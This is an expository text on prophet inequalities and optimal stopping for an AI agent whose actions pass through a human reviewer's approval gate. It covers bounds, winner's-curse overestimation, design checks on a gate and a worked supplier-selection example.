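An agent that is forced to choose can do much worse than the prophet even when it sees every value. Li and Wu (2026), in *Minimization Prophet Inequality with Bounded Costs*, describe a chooser who must accept one of several costs. Suppose an agent has to fix a security flaw tonight. The first fix is sure to cause an hour of downtime. A later one causes none 99% of the time and 100 hours otherwise. The agent expects an hour of downtime either way, but the prophet expects only 0.01 hours, because it uses the first fix only when the second would fail. Making the failure rarer and worse can raise the agent's expected downtime to any multiple of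 the prophet's. *Competition Complexity of Min-Prophet Inequalities* (2026) notes that this can happen even if all the costs have the same distribution, and studies how many extra options would let the chooser catch up.

Limiting how much the costs can vary restores a guarantee. If the highest possible cost is $b$ times the lowest, Li and Wu show that a single threshold keeps the chooser's average cost within $2\sqrt{b}$ times the prophet's. If the costs also share one distribution and $b$ is at most 10, the last option's cost is never very high, and their better rule keeps the average within 2.34 times the prophet's. These results apply to a chooser without a reviewer, because they require the last option to be always available.

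A guarantee can also bound the difference between the two averages instead of their ratio. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the best rule's average is within 1/4 of the prophet's when the values are independent, and within about 0.111 when they also share a distribution. Hill and Kertz proved both results, as Mahdian, Mao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Additively Competitive Secretaries*. The difference is largest when an action worth 1/2 that is certain to be approved comes before one worth 1 with an even chance of approval. The agent then averages 0.5 and the prophet 0.75, a ratio of 2/3. In the cases where the ratio approaches one half, one prize is so large that the difference is tiny compared with it.

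For correlated values, where the ratio can vanish, the best possible bound on the difference is $1/e$, about 0.37. An agent can reach it at a gate with immediate verdicts by drawing one threshold at random between $1/e$ and 1, with density $1/t$. If the best acceptable action is worth $m$, the agent collects at least its threshold whenever that is below $m$, and so averages at least

$$\int_{1/e}^{m} t \cdot \frac{1}{t}\,dt = m - \frac{1}{e}.$$

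A bound on the difference can still hold when values are negative, but it is weaker. If values range from −1,000 to 10 and the chooser has to take something, the bound of 1/4 becomes a quarter of 1,010, or about 253, which is too large to be useful when the most the chooser can gain is 10. The bound also still requires the chooser to see each value correctly.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Real agents estimate values, and the action with the highest estimate is often one the agent has overestimated. If ten plans are equally good, the one that looks best is simply the one with the most favourable error. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for plans that do differ, with normally distributed values and errors. The best-looking of $N$ plans is overestimated by

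$$\sqrt{v(1-\lambda)}\;m_N$$

on average, where $v$ is the variance of the errors, $\lambda$ is the share of the variance in the estimates that reflects real differences, and $m_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ standard normal draws. For ten plans, $m_N$ is 1.54. If the plans' true values average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are equally large, the best-looking plan has an average estimate of 7.18 and an average true value of 6.09.

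The agent can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average, from $s$ to $\mu + \lambda(s - \mu)$, before it applies a threshold. This can also change the order of the plans. Suppose the average is 5. A familiar kind of plan with an estimate of 8 and $\lambda = 0.9$ is worth 7.7 on average, while an unfamiliar one with an estimate of 9 and $\lambda = 0.4$ is worth 6.6.

These numbers can understate the effect on safety. Suppose one plan in 100 is dangerous because it skips a backup, and such plans always look best because they are faster. If an agent drafts ten plans and submits the best-looking one, it submits a dangerous plan 9.6% of the time. A designer who measured how many drafts were dangerous would expect 1%.

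More data doesn't always help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the measurements contain no noise but the fitted model has the wrong shape. With one choice of numbers, the option chosen using the model has a predicted value of 90% of the true optimum, but its real value is zero.

Kim and Perchet (2026), in *Learning in Prophet Inequalities with Noisy Observations*, prove that noisy estimates can drive the ratio to zero even when the agent knows how the true values are distributed. Suppose each of 1,000 actions has a one-in-1,000 chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Hundreds of worthless actions get high estimates by chance, so the agent can't reliably pick out the few valuable ones. Even an agent that sees every estimate before choosing averages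 less than 0.02, while the prophet averages 0.63. Kim and Perchet recover a guarantee of $1 - 1/e$ for long sequences of similar options, but only if the agent can learn to predict values from observable features and the prophet's average doesn't shrink too fast. Their agent subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate before acting on it.

### Averages and single runs

A standard rule can meet its guarantee on average and still fail almost every time, as *Prophet Inequalities via the Expected Competitive Ratio* (Ezra, Leonardi and colleagues, 2022) shows. In a gated version of the paper's example, the first action is worth 1 and is sure to be approved, and the second is worth 102 but the reviewer approves it only 1% of the time. The prophet averages 2.01. An agent that sets its threshold at half of this, 1.005, skips the first action. It averages 1.02, which meets the guarantee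 of half the prophet's average, but it ends with nothing 99% of the time.

Ezra and colleagues propose calculating the ratio separately for each run and averaging the results. On this measure, taking the sure action scores 0.99 and the threshold rule scores 0.01. If the average is $c$, the agent gets at least $c/2$ of the prophet's value in at least a fraction $c/2$ of runs. But when the agent chooses one option and the order is the worst possible, no rule can guarantee an average above $1/e$. Ezra and colleagues also acknowledge that this measure, too, can favour choices a cautious person would avoid.

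A loss of 1 on every decision has the same average as a loss of 10,000 on one decision in 10,000. A company that could not survive the large loss needs to know how likely that loss is, which neither kind of ratio measures.

### How far the worst case is from an ordinary one

The one-half guarantee is low because of cases where a long shot follows a sure action. These cases can't arise if every action has the same distribution of values and the same chance of approval, as successive quotes from one market might. An agent can then set a single threshold that one acceptable action clears on average, and get at least 0.63 of the prophet's average. If it starts with a higher threshold and lowers it as the options run out, the guarantee rises to 0.745. Kertz showed in 1986 that no rule can guarantee more, and in 2017 Correa and colleagues found a rule that achieves it. The result applies to a gate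 with immediate, independent verdicts, by the reduction lemma. It is still only a minimum, and the uniform example does much better, at 0.91.

A low ratio against the prophet doesn't mean that the agent chose badly. In the worst case for one half, both available strategies earn the same, so the agent is doing as well as anyone could without foresight. A more useful benchmark for judging the agent's rule is the best feasible policy, which has the same information as the agent and uses it perfectly. The ratio to the prophet is the product of two others:

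$$\frac{\text{agent}}{\text{prophet}} = \frac{\text{agent}}{\text{best feasible policy}} \times \frac{\text{best feasible policy}}{\text{prophet}}.$$

A better submission rule can raise only the first factor, and raising the second requires better information or a different gate. In the uniform example with an 80% chance of approval, an agent with the median threshold averages 0.436. The first factor is 0.70 and the second is 0.91, so the agent's rule causes most of the shortfall. When the reviewer's type is unknown, the second factor can be very small, as in the example with doubling values.

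### What worst-case rules are good for

Computing the best feasible policy takes detailed knowledge of the values and acceptance probabilities, but a worst-case rule can need much less. The threshold $M/2$, half of the prophet's average, requires only one number and tolerates errors in it. The earlier proof shows that any threshold $T$ between 0 and $M$ secures at least the smaller of $T$ and $M - T$. If the designer's estimate of $M$ is 20% too high or too low, the floor drops from $0.5M$ to $0.4M$. Reordering the options or spreading out their values doesn't lower it further, as long as $M$ stays the same.

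Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities*, find that $M$ is nearly as useful as full knowledge when all the options have the same distribution. A chooser can guarantee 0.7419 with $M$ alone, compared with 0.7454 with the whole distribution. A very simple rule guarantees 0.69. The chooser draws a random time between 0 and 1 for each option, considers the options in order of time, and lowers the threshold in a straight line from $M$ to zero. When the options have different distributions and arrive in random order, Feng and colleagues prove a guarantee of 0.6902, slightly above the previous record of 0.688, which required full knowledge.

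Rules that rely on more detail can fail if the detail is wrong. Kehne and Kesselheim (2025), in *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time*, point out that the 0.745 rule has no guarantee if the assumed distribution is wrong, while the secretary rule always guarantees $1/e$. They also design compromise rules for a chooser without a reviewer. One such rule passes over the first 8% of a long sequence, then takes an option only if it is the best so far and clears a threshold based on the assumed distribution. After 77% of the sequence, it drops the threshold and takes any option that is the best so far. This rule guarantees 0.66 if the assumed distribution is right and 0.20 if it is wrong.

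A worst-case rule is therefore a sensible starting point for a new gate, when the designer has few records. Harada, Kawase and Sumita (2025), in *Online Algorithms for Repeated Optimal Stopping*, note that one past sample of each option is enough to guarantee half. They also warn that a fixed worst-case rule can be too conservative when the same kind of decision recurs, because it does not adjust based on earlier decisions.

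The agent's ability to learn depends on which options the gate records. Harada and colleagues study a chooser that must do at least as well as a safe baseline in each round while it improves. If it sees only the options that came up before it stopped, its total shortfall over $T$ rounds can be of order $T/\log T$, so its average result barely improves. If it also sees the later options, it can keep the shortfall to roughly $\sqrt{T}$ and match the baseline in each round with high probability. A gate should therefore log every candidate action, including those that came up after the decision. Since the reviewer never judged most of these, someone should review a sample of them afterwards.

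### Judging a particular gate

A designer can start by checking the model's assumptions against the logs.

| Assumption | How to test it | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Passed-over actions expire | Try to run a sample of them later | Submit the best action first |
| Verdicts are immediate | Count the candidates that lapse during each review | Use the thresholds for delayed verdicts |
| One verdict doesn't predict the next | Compare refusal rates after a refusal and overall | Update the acceptance probabilities after each refusal |
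| Verdicts don't depend on value | Compare approval rates for high-value and low-value actions | Estimate a separate rate for each range of values |
| Estimates are accurate and no harm is hidden | Compare estimates with results, and have experts look for harm | Correct the estimates and include the expected harm |
| The agent has the reviewer's aims | Have experts compare submitted actions with discarded ones | Set a fixed standard for approval |

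The next step is to compute the best policy for the conditions found in the logs. Backward induction is enough when there are few options and the agent has little to remember. Otherwise, the designer can simulate several rules on past sequences. Estimating the rate of rare harm takes many simulated decisions. If a rule causes harm once in 240 decisions, 10,000 simulated decisions will contain only about 42 cases, give or take 13.

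Along with the ratio, the report on the gate should give the expected value, how often a harmful action runs, how often no action runs, and how long verdicts take. It should also repeat the calculation with the inputs changed by as much as they might be wrong.

### A small gate, worked through

Suppose an agent must find a new supplier for a company's backups. Three offers come up in turn, and each would save $1,000 or $400, with equal probability. Each supplier holds its offer open during review, but the next offer lapses in the meantime. One offer in 100 comes from a supplier with a security flaw that would cost the company $100,000, and the agent can't tell these offers from the others. The reviewer approves 90% of sound offers and 40% of flawed ones, and her verdicts are independent.

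This calculation first ignores the flaws, as the basic model does. The last offer is worth 0.9 × $700 = $630 on average. The agent should submit the second offer if it would save $1,000, for an expected $900, and otherwise wait for the third. The average of $900 and $630 is $765, which is the expected value of passing on the first offer. If the first offer would save $1,000, submitting it brings an expected $900 plus a 10% chance of falling back on the third, or $963 in total. If it would save only $400, the agent should wait. The agent's expected value is therefore the average of $963 and $765, or $864. The prophet averages $900, so the ratio is 0.96, far above the floor of one third for this delay.

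Each submission has a 0.4% chance of letting a flawed offer through, for an expected loss of $400. The agent makes an average of 1.05 submissions per decision, so flawed offers cost $421 per decision. Sound offers still save $857, leaving a net saving of $436. The agent should also no longer submit the last offer if it would save only $400, because the expected saving (0.891 × $400, or about $356) is less than the expected loss of $400.

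| Case | Average saving | Ratio to the prophet | A flawed offer goes through | No offer goes through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring flaws | $864 | 0.96 | never | 6% |
| With flaws, same rule | $436 | 0.49 | 1 in 238 decisions | 6% |
| With flaws, best rule | $443 | 0.49 | 1 in 277 | 19% |
| Best rule, immediate verdicts | $456 | 0.51 | 1 in 269 | 17% |
| Best rule, reviewer approves 10% of flawed offers | $752 | 0.84 | 1 in 949 | 6% |

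Without a gate, the agent would lose $84 per decision on average, so this gate is worth having. The original rule earns 98% as much as the best feasible policy, so a better rule would gain little. Immediate verdicts would raise the basic model's floor from one third to one half but add only $13 to the average saving. A reviewer who caught more flawed offers would add $309 without changing the floor.

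The average also doesn't show the risk. Under the original rule, 100 decisions carry a 34% chance of letting at least one flawed offer through, and one such offer cancels the savings from about 117 decisions.

The result depends heavily on inputs that are hard to measure. If the designer estimated the 40% from about 100 test items, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, and the average saving under the original rule could range from $541 to $331. If two offers in 100 are flawed instead of one, that rule barely breaks even.
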